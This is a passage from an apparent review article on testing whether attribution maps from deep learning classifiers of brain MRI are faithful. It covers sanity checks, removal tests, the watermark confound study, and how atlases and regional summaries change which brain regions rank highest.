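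Other groups have altered scans in different ways. Bass, da Silva and colleagues (2020), in *ICAM*, simulated lesions in the cortex to develop a network that generates its own maps, and Wang and colleagues ran a synthetic test on the hippocampus. *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning* artificially enlarged the lateral ventricles and used the average difference between the altered and original scans as the reference for seven attribution methods. That reference shows where the scans changed, but not whether the network used the change. Researchers who alter scans for a network they trained on something else have to establish that separately.

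Researchers know the location of an inserted lesion to the pixel, whereas a corrected regional measure has only an approximate outline from an atlas. They can also vary the lesion's position from person to person and make it as faint as they like. Siegel and colleagues object that the network then learns to detect an artificial pattern, so a method's success may be weak evidence that it works on subtle natural differences. Inserting a lesion doesn't get rid of suppressors either. Oliveira and colleagues blended their lesions with the tissue underneath, and point out that a network could use the surrounding tissue to work out what the lesion would look like without the underlying tissue.

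Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026), in *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, try to make inserted lesions realistic by painting them with a generative model. The user marks a box on a healthy slice, and the model fills it with something that looks like a lesion, leaving every pixel outside the box unchanged. The lesions blend in well in the better examples. However, the model learned what a lesion looks like from the artificial blobs of the earlier benchmark, so the appearance of the lesion itself, which matters most, can't be more realistic than those blobs.

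The numerical evidence is also thin. Wilming and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of a standard vision network. The distance from the slices with lesions was 41.69 for images produced by one of their two models and 41.75 for the untouched healthy slices. As they point out, the lesion is such a small part of the image that it hardly affects the measure. The method would become much more useful if someone trained it on real lesions and asked radiologists to judge the results.

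For now, the choice of test should depend on the disease. Inserted lesions are a fair model of multiple sclerosis or small strokes, which leave distinct spots. For the diffuse thinning of cortex in Alzheimer's disease, the corrected measures are closer to the real problem, and they also use genuine scans.

### How far the ranking carries

Siegel and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used two kinds of structural scan and mainly one network design, a ResNet-50. They got the same pattern with a DenseNet-121, but that is also a convolutional network, and they did not test transformers. That test also used the same tasks and the same British volunteers. Differences between hospitals and scanners, which affect most clinical data sets, had little effect on their data.

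The ranking may not hold for functional MRI. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, trained convolutional networks to recognise what a person was doing or feeling from brain activity maps. The data came from three experiments with 44 to 58 people each. They compared the attribution maps with a standard statistical analysis of the same data, and also tested whether the networks' decisions depended on the highlighted voxels. Gradient maps and SmoothGrad agreed better with the standard analysis, while DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and LRP were better at identifying the voxels the networks' decisions depended on.

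This is close to the opposite of what Siegel and colleagues found for LRP, and several differences could account for it. An activity map has different contrast from an anatomical scan, the networks were much smaller, and the test of faithfulness removed voxels instead of checking their location. But the result also raises the possibility that SmoothGrad's maps look anatomically right partly because the method responds to regions related to the label even when the network makes little use of them. The corrected measures partly address this, because with them the network has to use the target to predict anything. They can't show whether SmoothGrad also leaves out things the network uses, such as suppressors spread thinly across the brain, which the cut at the 99th percentile would remove from the map anyway.

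Thomas and colleagues recommend DeepLift, Integrated Gradients or LRP for understanding the model, and gradient methods for learning about the brain. For structural MRI, the evidence supports starting with SmoothGrad and adding Input × Gradient or DeepLift as a check. Siegel and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad to these two mainly because it needs no baseline, and the scores alone are not enough to rule out the other two. The University of Tübingen's project *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging* (2026–2028) is meant to extend the corrected measures to more architectures and to clinically relevant patterns.

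A researcher who uses a different network can run the test directly by training the same design on a corrected regional measure and checking whether the chosen attribution method finds the region. This takes a lot of computing time and data. In the pilot work for the corrected measures, each network took about two days to train on a high-end graphics processor, and the training set contained more than 36,000 scans. A hospital with 500 scans could train on the UK Biobank data instead, but the test would then show how the method behaves on a network trained on far more data than the hospital's own network.

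## Checking that the map reflects what the model learned

Nobody knows the right region for the hospital's own network, but the researcher can check whether its map depends, as it should, on the trained weights, the labels and the voxels that drive the output. The quickest of these checks takes minutes, and the slowest takes one extra training run.

### Randomising the weights

The best-known test comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They noticed that an edge filter, which involves no model at all, produced pictures very like the maps of some popular attribution methods. So they destroyed the model step by step and watched whether the maps changed:

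1. Make maps for a set of test images with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and map the same images again.
3. Do the same to the layer below, and so on down to the input, until nothing learned remains.
4. At each step, measure how similar the new maps are to the originals.

A map that hardly changes when the network's weights are randomized fails the test, because it can't be showing what the network learned. On photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps passed. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation was one of the methods that agreed with LRP about the ventricles in multiple sclerosis, but because it failed this test, its agreement adds little evidence.

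Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. A bird in the original photograph was still recognisable in their maps after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation stayed high with absolute values, but fell to zero almost at once with signed values. Both methods multiply the gradient by the image (or by its difference from a baseline), so the image remains visible in the map even if the gradient is noise.

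The zero-valued background of a skull-stripped scan makes this worse, because Input × Gradient scores it as zero whatever the weights. If the background takes up half the voxels, the rank correlation of the absolute values over the whole image is about 0.86 even when the two networks' scores inside the brain are unrelated, because both maps rank brain above background. If the signs are kept, and positive and negative scores are equally common, the background sits in the middle of the ranking and the expected correlation is zero. The comparison should therefore cover only voxels inside the brain and include both signed and absolute values.

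The similarity measure can mislead in other ways. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a built-in map from an image classifier whose top 10% of patches overlapped with the original's by only 0.109 after full randomisation, about what chance would give, yet the cosine similarity between the two maps was still 0.963. Smooth maps without negative values nearly always have a high cosine similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found something similar for LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole patches of similar pixels. On two networks, randomisation greatly changed the ranking of the pixels, but the edge patterns in the maps still correlated at about 0.86 because the patch outlines come from the image. A brain map averaged by atlas region would have the same problem, so it is better to run the test on the voxel map.

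### What a pass or a failure means

Researchers soon began to use weight randomisation to rank attribution methods, but it ranks them poorly. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared its results with those of an occlusion test on the same photographs. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly under randomisation but were much better than the gradient methods at identifying the pixels that affected the output.

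Binder and colleagues trace part of this conflict to noise. SSIM, a common similarity score, includes the covariance between the two maps as a factor. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so their SSIM is also near zero, which is almost the best possible result on this test. A method that returned random numbers would therefore pass easily, and the noise in gradient maps can help them pass too.

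The other part comes from randomising the network from the top. Write the half-randomised network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the early layers, still intact, and g for the later layers, now random. If φ does not respond to some voxel, then f can't respond to it either, whatever g is. A faithful map must give that voxel a score near zero both before and after, so the two maps ought to keep some resemblance. Networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, change even less. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network (a ResNet-34), its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. Many brain classifiers are ResNets. The argument loses most of its force once every layer is random, so the last step of the test deserves more weight than how quickly the similarity falls.

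Even a failure at the last step has more than one possible explanation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task confounds the test. In some tasks, an untrained network would also highlight the object that matters, so the trained and random maps agree even if the method is sensitive to the weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes from this that a failure on one task doesn't prove the method is generally insensitive to the weights.

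Passing the test proves even less. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats it as necessary but not sufficient, and *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example from brain tumour MRI. Randomising each model's deeper layers reduced the maps' rank correlation with the originals to 0.19 or lower, so every model's maps passed. But the original maps located the tumours poorly. They depended on the models' weights, but were not evidence that the models had based their decisions on tumour tissue.

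### Retraining on shuffled labels

A more realistic control than a network with random weights is one with the same design as the real network, fully trained on the same scans but with the diagnoses shuffled among the training participants. Shuffling removes any real link between anatomy and diagnosis that the network could learn. Both networks are then used to map the same test scans. If the hippocampus is as bright in the shuffled network's map as in the real one's, its brightness does not reflect the link between hippocampus and diagnosis.

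A network trained on shuffled labels has to memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues trained one to more than 95% accuracy on the training set, while its accuracy on new images stayed at chance. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke into disconnected pieces. Guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit. The digit was also clearly visible in the Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient maps, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake these maps for genuine explanations.

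For brain scans, labels should be shuffled by person, so that repeated scans of one patient share a label, as they do in the real data. Training accuracy also needs checking, because a network with strong safeguards against overfitting may never memorise the false labels, and the test is then little more than another version of weight randomisation. Training one network on shuffled labels is enough to expose a gross failure, and repeating this many times can provide null maps for a significance test.

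### Comparing the map with an edge filter and the scan itself

Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why a convolutional network can draw edges without having learned anything. Take a network with one 3 × 3 filter w, which slides over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is then

gradient = Σ aₖwₖ, over the nine filter positions that cover the pixel

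where aₖ is 1 if the filter's result at that position was positive and 0 if it was not. In a uniform area all nine results have the same sign, so the gradient is either the sum of all nine weights or zero, and it is the same for every pixel there. At a boundary some results are positive and others negative. The gradient takes a different value, and the boundary shows up in the map. This happens with random weights too. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar holds for deep networks, but their untrained deep networks behaved as if it did.

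To check this, researchers can run an edge filter over each scan, take absolute values, and then smooth, threshold and score the result exactly as they would an attribution map. The Laplace filter, a common choice, subtracts the value at a point from those of its immediate neighbours. They can then do the same with the raw scan, treating brightness as attribution. As with the artificial lesions of Oliveira and colleagues, finding the expected region is weak evidence that the map reflects what the model learned if the edge filter finds it just as well.

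*GNN-VIEW* (2026), written for models of the Earth system, correlates the trained model's map with the random model's map, and each map with the input, using five sets of random weights. If all three correlations are high, the maps come mostly from the input. If only the trained model's map resembles the input scan, training has had some effect, and the resemblance may reflect what the model learned, since atrophy moves the edges of structures and a good classifier may well use those edges.

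Few brain studies run these baselines before they discuss anatomy, although some limit their anatomical claims. *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports a bright rim around the brain in its maps. Pending such checks, it interprets the rim as information about the model rather than as a neuroanatomical finding.

### The watermark experiment

The most direct evidence that conspicuous structures attract attribution comes from photographs. Clark and colleagues made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the confounded version, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped predict the label. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, and the third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version,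 using five random initializations for each of five data splits.

The networks did learn different things. The table gives each network's AUROC, the probability that it correctly ranks a random picture of one animal against a random picture of the other (0.5 is chance).

| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
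| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the top row relied on the watermark, and their performance dropped when it stopped predicting the animal. The balanced networks performed about equally well in every test. If attribution maps reveal what a network has learned, they should differ between these two groups.

Clark and colleagues then took test pictures, each with and without the watermark, and measured

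relative importance = average |attribution| per watermark pixel / average |attribution| per pixel of the whole image

The watermark covers 12% of the image, so a relative importance of 2 means that about 24% of the attribution falls on it. The value for that area was close to 1 without the watermark, and around 2 with it for networks from all three kinds of training.

The next table shows the percentage of variation in relative importance that each factor explained (R²). Gradient SHAP is related to Integrated Gradients, and deconvolution is related to guided backpropagation. LRP-ε is close to the basic LRP rule, while LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately.

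| Map | Watermark present in the test picture | Confounded or balanced training | Any of the three kinds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | 31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 64 | 2 | 11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 10 |
| LRP-ε | 67 | 3 | 8 |
| LRP-αβ | 54 | 3 | 15 |
| Laplace edge filter | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw picture | 51 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the watermark had been informative or useless in training thus explained at most 3% of the variation. The figures in the last column are higher because the networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most attribution. The maps therefore showed the strongest sign of a shortcut in the networks that could not have learned it. For LRP-αβ on cat pictures, relative importance averaged 3.2 for those networks, 2.1 for the confounded ones and 1.8 for the balanced ones.

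Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with inverted coding, in which 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks trained on them performed equally well. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the attribution to its area. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted it, apparently because they respond more to edges than to brightness. In a separate experiment with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, brightening a whole picture raised the share of attribution that went to lightness for every method except deconvolution, again largely regardless of what the network had learned.

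Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience, rather than information about the label, mainly drives attribution. Their experiment clearly shows that a watermark appearing bright in a map is poor evidence that it is informative about the label. It shows less clearly whether the maps misrepresent the networks. The networks trained without watermarks did react to them, as their AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.847 on the confounded pictures, and a faithful map should show that reaction. A balanced network may also use the watermark as a suppressor. In addition, the absolute values hide whether the watermark pushed the score towards "dog", which is where confounded and balanced networks should differ most.

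### Ventricles and the edge of the brain

The ventricles are much like that watermark. They are large, contrast sharply with the tissue around them, and appear in every brain. They are also larger in people with Alzheimer's disease or multiple sclerosis than in healthy people, so a method that only follows edges or brightness will produce a group difference there, whatever the network uses. A researcher who finds such a difference should run the same group comparison on the edge-filter maps and the raw scans. If those show a difference of similar size, the attribution maps have added nothing. The same goes for the outer edge of the brain, which skull removal turns into the sharpest boundary in the image.

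Ordinary preprocessing can have an effect similar to that of inverted coding. Many researchers subtract the mean brightness before training, which can change whether the ventricles stand out in an Input × Gradient map. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5, and a voxel in a ventricle has the value 0.05 and gradient g. Input × Gradient gives the voxel 0.05g. For an equivalent network that takes mean-subtracted scans and produces identical outputs, it gives the same voxel (0.05 − 0.5)g = −0.45g, which is nine times as large in magnitude and has the opposite sign.

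It is unclear how far the watermark result applies to brain networks. Clark and colleagues used small convolutional networks, colour photographs and default settings, and they did not test the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. There is also good evidence against the broadest reading of their result. When Siegel and colleagues changed the label from caudate size to hippocampus size, the SmoothGrad highlight moved from the caudate to the hippocampus, whereas an edge filter would have produced the same map both times. LRP tended to highlight distant structures in those tasks, which fits the salience explanation much better.

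### Removing the highlighted voxels

None of the checks so far shows that the highlighted voxels matter to the output. The obvious way to find out is to take them away:

1. Rank the voxels, or small patches, by attribution.
2. Replace the top 5% and record the network's score for the original class.
3. Continue in steps of 5% and plot the score against the amount removed.
4. Repeat with a random ranking and with the edge filter's ranking.

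The network stays fixed throughout. If the map is faithful, its curve falls early and steeply. The map fails if its curve falls no faster than those of the controls. The random control should remove pieces of about the same size as the map does, since removing scattered single voxels damages an image differently from removing a solid block. An insertion test does the reverse, starting from an empty image and restoring the highest-ranked patches first.

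Removal tests share the main flaw of occlusion maps. A scan with holes in it is unlike the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Zero, the usual replacement value, also looks like fluid in a T1-weighted scan, so blacking out a patient's hippocampus imitates extreme atrophy and might raise the score for Alzheimer's disease.

*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes the swap test, which uses a better replacement, tissue from another person. For a scan classified as Alzheimer's disease, the test copies one patch of the patient's brain into the same place in a randomly chosen healthy person's scan and records how much the output changes. It repeats this for every patch and for several healthy people, then averages the results. The altered image still looks like a brain, apart from the seams. A removal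 test can use the same method by filling the highlighted voxels of the patient's scan from an aligned healthy one.

The choice of replacement can decide the result, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They trained a transformer on 792 breast MRI samples to distinguish malignant lesions, benign lesions and no lesion, then ran removal tests on 116 other samples. They filled the removed patches with black, white or the darkest value in the image, or used attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the transformer's calculations. The table gives the area under the removal curve, where lower is better, for a random ranking and the two best methods.

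| Replacement | Random ranking | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best methods seem barely better than chance. The "black" value was far below any brightness in the test scans, and it probably ruined the prediction wherever the patches were placed. All the values in that row are near one third, which is what a three-class network averages when its answer no longer depends on the image. Attention masking separates the methods clearly, and Poolpol and colleagues prefer it, but it works only for transformers, because a convolutional network needs some value at every voxel.

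They also warn against comparing maps for one class with maps that ignore class, because removing patches to lower the "malignant" score favours a map made for "malignant". When they averaged Grad-CAM over all three classes, its area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. Much of its lead had come from being made for a specific class. The network was only 57% accurate, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate networks. The effect of the replacement value is a more general problem, and a brain study should report results for at least two values.

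### When the tests disagree

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, ran several of these tests together on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They had 873,710 recordings and trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, starting each network from a different random state. The networks' average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They then compared 12 attribution methods.

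Arends and colleagues randomised the weights of one network, trained to detect atrial fibrillation. With most methods, the resulting maps lost all correlation with the originals. The maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation stayed partly correlated even when every layer was random, so they infer that these three methods do not fully depend on what the network has learned.

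The removal test replaced the most highly ranked 30% of each recording, one percent at a time, with values interpolated from the neighbouring points plus a little noise, a gentler change than substituting a flat line. SmoothGrad, which had done poorly under randomisation, was the best of the 12 methods on this test. Removing the points it ranked highest cut AUROC to about 0.50, which is chance level. AUROC fell to about 0.75 for most methods and was still 0.92 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's maps were also the most consistent between networks from different random starts, with an average correlation of 0.82, against 0.29 for the least consistent method.

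Binder and colleagues found the same conflict in photographs, with different methods on each side. I trust the removal test more here because it measures an effect on the output, while a leftover correlation may only mean that a random network also reacts to the steep parts of a heartbeat. But this result comes from electrocardiograms. On brain activity maps, Thomas and colleagues found SmoothGrad worse than Integrated Gradients and LRP at identifying what the network's decisions depended on, so the removal test has to be run on the network in question.

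### Better overlap with a lesion

A map that lands on the lesion still needs these checks. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested this on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 people with one of three types of brain tumour. They trained one network normally and another with an extra penalty that made its Grad-CAM maps follow the image when they flipped or cropped it. They gave neither network the tumour outlines during training.

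| Measure | Normal training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribution inside the tumour (RMA) | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region-removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The penalty moved the maps towards the tumours, but of the three faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. These differences are small compared with the variation between the five folds. The scores also come from two different networks, and a network that is more robust to missing patches would get a worse deletion score even if its maps were just as faithful. Akter and colleagues therefore claim only that the better overlap did not bring a consistent gain in faithfulness.

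Earlier work had shown that a classifier can tell the tumour types in this data set apart from parts of the image outside the tumour, using the surrounding anatomy and the way the slices were chosen. For pituitary tumours, both networks were correct about 94% of the time, while at most 5.1% of the attribution fell inside the tumour. If the networks were using the rest of the slice, those maps were faithful, and a map centred on the tumour would have been misleading.

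## Turning a voxel map into regional scores without choosing regions first

An attribution map at one-millimetre resolution has more than a million scores inside the brain, while a region-based analysis usually gives one number for each of a hundred or so regions. To compare the two, researchers reduce the map to regional scores after training the classifier, the compromise that Schrouff describes. This involves several choices, almost any of which can change which region ranks highest.

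### Three regions, seven summaries

Suppose an atlas has three regions. Region A, roughly the size of a hippocampus, has 4,000 voxels, each with an attribution of 0.010. Region B has 100,000 voxels, of which 98,000 have an attribution of 0.001 and the other 2,000 form a hot spot at 0.051, so its mean is 0.002. Region C has 5,000 voxels, half at +0.030 and half at −0.030.

| Summary | A | B | C | Order |
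|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 40 | 200 | 0 | B, A, C |
| Signed mean | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Absolute sum | 40 | 200 | 150 | B, C, A |
| Absolute mean | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.030 | C, A, B |
| 99th percentile of absolute values | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.030 | B, C, A |
| Share of absolute values above 0.005 | 100% | 2% | 100% | A and C, then B |
| Share of absolute values above 0.040 | 0% | 2% | 0% | B, then A and C |

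The sum measures a region's total contribution, and the mean measures its contribution per voxel. A high percentile picks up a hot spot that the mean would dilute, but only if the hot spot covers enough of the region. Region B's hot spot is too small, so its 95th percentile is only 0.001.

Region C looks irrelevant if the signs are kept, because its positive and negative values cancel. A network can produce this pattern by detecting a boundary, since an edge filter weights one side positively and the other negatively. Absolute values prevent the cancellation, but they lose the direction of the effect and stop random noise from averaging out. *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning* used absolute values and lists the failure to separate positive from negative attribution as a limitation. Signed sums are especially useful with Integrated Gradients, because the regional sums add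 up to the difference between the network's output for the scan and its output for the baseline, provided that voxels outside the atlas are counted too. Reporting both versions makes sense, since a region with a large absolute sum and a signed sum near zero is worth examining more closely.

### Correcting for region size

On real maps, a region's summed attribution depends mostly on its size, as Böhle and colleagues found when they added up the attribution in each atlas region for their Alzheimer's network. With guided backpropagation, the sums for the cerebral white matter and the cerebellum were higher in healthy people than in patients.

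*Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Rieke, Eitel and colleagues, 2018) has the same problem, because it summed gradients over the regions of the AAL atlas. The middle temporal gyrus had the largest share in patients, 6.1% of the total, which the paper took as agreement with the medical literature. But that region is very large in the atlas. If it held 5% of the brain's volume, an even spread would give it 5% of the total, only slightly less than 6.1%.

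Dividing by size has the opposite weakness. The mean of a small region rests on few voxels, so noise can easily push it to the top or bottom of the list. If the noise in each voxel were independent, the mean of a 100-voxel region would vary ten times as much as that of a 10,000-voxel region. Liu, Masurkar and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizable deep learning model for early Alzheimer's disease detection from structural MRIs*, therefore excluded five regions of fewer than 120 voxels. (Two of the five, the inferior lateral ventricles, nevertheless appear among the salient regions in the paper's discussion.)

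Correcting for region volume can change which regions rank highest. When *OpenMAP-BrainAge* (2025) divided gradients by region volume in a network that predicts age, most of the top regions were white matter structures and ventricles. The top four were the two limbs of the internal capsule, a compact band of nerve fibres, on each side of the brain. *AXIAL* (2024), which diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from two-dimensional slices, reports several summaries side by side, and the choice of summary can change which side of the brain appears more important. In one of its maps, the highlighted part of the hippocampus is larger on the left (1,921 against 1,728), but its mean attribution is higher on the right (0.628 against 0.614).

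Another solution is to divide a region's relevance by its average in healthy controls, a ratio that Böhle and colleagues called "gain". They found the highest gains in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus and amygdala. But the ratio is unstable when the control average is small. For example, a relevance of 0.010 gives a gain of 50 if the control average is 0.0002, but 100 if it is 0.0001. When Böhle and colleagues varied the LRP setting that controls negative contributions, the top ten regions by gain changed a lot, while the top ten by sum changed least. This is weak evidence for using the sum, because region size affects the sum and doesn't change with the setting.

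Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, use a difference instead of a ratio:

W = (observed relevance − expected relevance) / standard deviation of the residuals in controls

A regression fitted to healthy people predicts the expected mean relevance in each of 100 regions from a person's age, sex, brain size and scanner field strength. Software outlines the regions on the person's own scan, which avoids much of the mismatch between a patient's hippocampus and the atlas's. However, atrophy then reduces the number of voxels over which relevance is averaged. If a hippocampus shrinks from 4,000 voxels to 3,200 and its total relevance stays at 40, its mean rises 25%, from 0.010 to 0.0125, even though the network gives the region no more weight. Reports should therefore include the total as well as the mean.

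### Averaging across people

A group map is usually the average of the individual maps, so a few people with very large values can dominate it. Suppose one region scores 0.010 in all ten patients, while another scores 0.001 in nine and 0.100 in the tenth. The second region has the higher average, 0.0109, although it scores high in only one patient.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by ranking the regions within each scan by mean attribution, then taking each region's median rank across the test set. In the example, the consistent region would come first. Ranks remove differences in scale between people, but they don't show how far the top region is ahead of the others.

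A milder remedy is to scale each map to a total of one. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (2026), a functional MRI study, does this with summed absolute Input × Gradient, so each region's score is its share of the total. It then compares a region's share for one stimulus category with the same region's share for all the others. Region size has little effect on this comparison because the region is the same on both sides.

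Researchers should keep each participant's scores, whatever method they use. In *Neural decoding of Aristotle tactile illusion using deep learning-based fMRI classification*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculated a mean for every region in each of 30 participants. For the regions that scored significantly above the overall average, they plotted every participant's value, so readers can see whether a few people produced the result. An average would also have hidden the difference between the two patients in Böhle and colleagues' study whose maps highlighted different lobes.

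### Smoothing and thresholding

Researchers smooth maps to reduce speckle and to allow for imperfect alignment between people. Smoothing also moves attribution out of small structures. Suppose a 10 mm cube contains all of a map's attribution, spread evenly. After a Gaussian blur with a width of 8 mm (measured at half its height), about 39% remains inside the cube. The same blur would leave about 83% inside a cube the size of region B. A 2.4 mm blur leaves about 78% inside the 10 mm cube.

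The order of blurring and taking absolute values also matters. If region C's positive and negative voxels are finely mixed, blurring the signed map first cancels them out, and taking absolute values afterwards cannot recover them.

A threshold can be relative or fixed. *Comparison of Convolutional neural network training parameters for detecting Alzheimers disease* (2020) displayed the top 30% of values in its smoothed maps, whereas Siegel and colleagues kept the top 1%. A relative threshold always keeps some voxels, even in a map of pure noise. Liu and colleagues instead used a fixed gradient of 0.001, the size they observed in the background outside the brain, and scored each region by its share of voxels above that value.

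Using the background as a noise level makes sense only if the map has low values there. In *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning*, the maps from the plain gradient and guided backpropagation were brightest outside the brain, so a threshold taken from the background could have removed most of the values inside it. According to the same paper, using different thresholds and smoothing for different attribution methods biases any comparison between them.

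### How the atlas changes the answer

An atlas applied after training still determines which voxels are added together. Bohland, Bokil and colleagues (2009), in *The Brain Atlas Concordance Problem*, measured how much the choice of atlas matters by labelling the left half of one brain with eight atlases. On average, a region in one atlas overlapped about five regions in another, and some pairs of atlases agreed no better than random divisions of the brain. Agreement was best for large deep structures such as the thalamus and putamen.

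Their main example shows how a boundary can split an effect. The "superior temporal" region of the ICBM atlas has 33% of its volume in AAL's superior temporal gyrus and 36% in AAL's middle temporal gyrus. It covers 71% of the first AAL region and 35% of the second. Suppose a map has an attribution of 0.010 throughout the ICBM region and zero elsewhere. Under AAL, the superior temporal gyrus has the higher mean, 0.0071 against 0.0035, but the middle temporal gyrus has the higher sum, with 36% of the total attribution against 33%. Someone using ICBM would report one strong region, while two people using AAL could disagree about which of two weaker regions matters more if one ranked them by mean and the other by sum.

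Coarse maps make this worse. A single Grad-CAM cell can cover 4,096 voxels, slightly more than all of region A. Unless the cell lines up with the region, some of its attribution will spill into neighbouring regions. A finer atlas then labels the attribution more specifically than the map's resolution supports.

Published checks with a second atlas have mostly found the same top-ranked regions or features. *Identifying Influential nodes in Brain Networks via Self-Supervised Graph-Transformer* (2024) found that most of its top 20% of regions overlapped under two atlases, although the frontal lobe differed. *Integrated Brain Connectivity Analysis with fMRI, DTI, and sMRI* (2024) found the same top features with two atlases, but less distinct patterns with one of them. Results across all regions can be much less stable. In *The homotopic connectivity of the functional brain*, which analyses links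 between matching areas of the two hemispheres, results from different atlases correlated at only 0.35 and 0.37. Changing the activation threshold had less effect, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. None of these three studies scored a classifier of structural scans, so they are a better guide to the size of the risk than to its likely effect on a particular map.

Prediction accuracy doesn't help in choosing an atlas. *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease* (Samper-González, Burgos and colleagues, 2018) found no difference in performance between classifiers that used different atlases.

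The researcher should therefore repeat the scoring with at least two atlases drawn on different principles, and report the range of ranks for each structure that the text discusses. Because region names don't match between atlases, the researcher has to compare the top regions by the volume they share. A plain grid is also useful because it involves no anatomical assumptions. On photographs and chest X-rays, Achara and colleagues got nearly identical correlations between models whether they used grids or regions that follow image edges. For brain scans, however, they used only an atlas, and a stable correlation over all regions doesn't guarantee that any single region keeps its rank.

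### Regions formed from the map itself

Clustering groups voxels without using atlas boundaries, so a hot spot that straddles two atlas regions stays in one piece. The researcher thresholds the map, joins neighbouring voxels that pass, discards very small groups, and then looks up which structures each cluster covers.

Clusters depend on the threshold used to form them. If two hot spots in the temporal lobe are joined by a bridge of voxels with values of 0.006, a threshold of 0.005 gives one long cluster and a threshold of 0.008 gives two. Reports should therefore show the extent of clusters at several thresholds. A cluster's high mean is not evidence that the cluster is meaningful, because its voxels were selected for their high values. One way to avoid this circularity is to form the clusters on half of the participants and score them on the other half. Testing whether a cluster is larger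 than chance would produce is a separate step that requires null maps.

### Covering one region at a time

Region-wise occlusion gives regional scores without a voxel map, by covering each atlas region in turn and recording how much the network's output falls. Rieke and colleagues did this with the AAL atlas and a network that was 77% accurate. The scores were concentrated in far fewer regions than those from summed gradients. In patients, the middle temporal gyrus had 29.7% of the total, the inferior temporal gyrus 14.8% and the hippocampus 4.1%.

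These scores also depend on region size, since covering a larger region removes more of the scan. A more basic problem is that the method covers only one region at a time. Rieke and colleagues note that it cannot handle relevance spread over a large area, and the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) adds that it ignores the connections between regions. As in any occlusion map, regions that carry the same information can also hide each other's importance.

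The reverse test keeps one region and covers everything else. Alghamdi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Biometric Brain Modeling*, ran both tests on networks that predicted sex and age, using 116 regions. Covering single regions gave flat or inconsistent results, while keeping single regions picked out plausible areas such as the precuneus and parts of the cerebellum. Alghamdi suspects the flat results mean the networks relied on scanner effects or other global artefacts, but redundancy between regions would produce the same pattern. The results from keeping single regions also need caution, because a scan with only one region left is even less like the training data than a scan with one region missing. The networks had also overfitted, which makes their behaviour on such images hard to predict.

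### Training on separate slices

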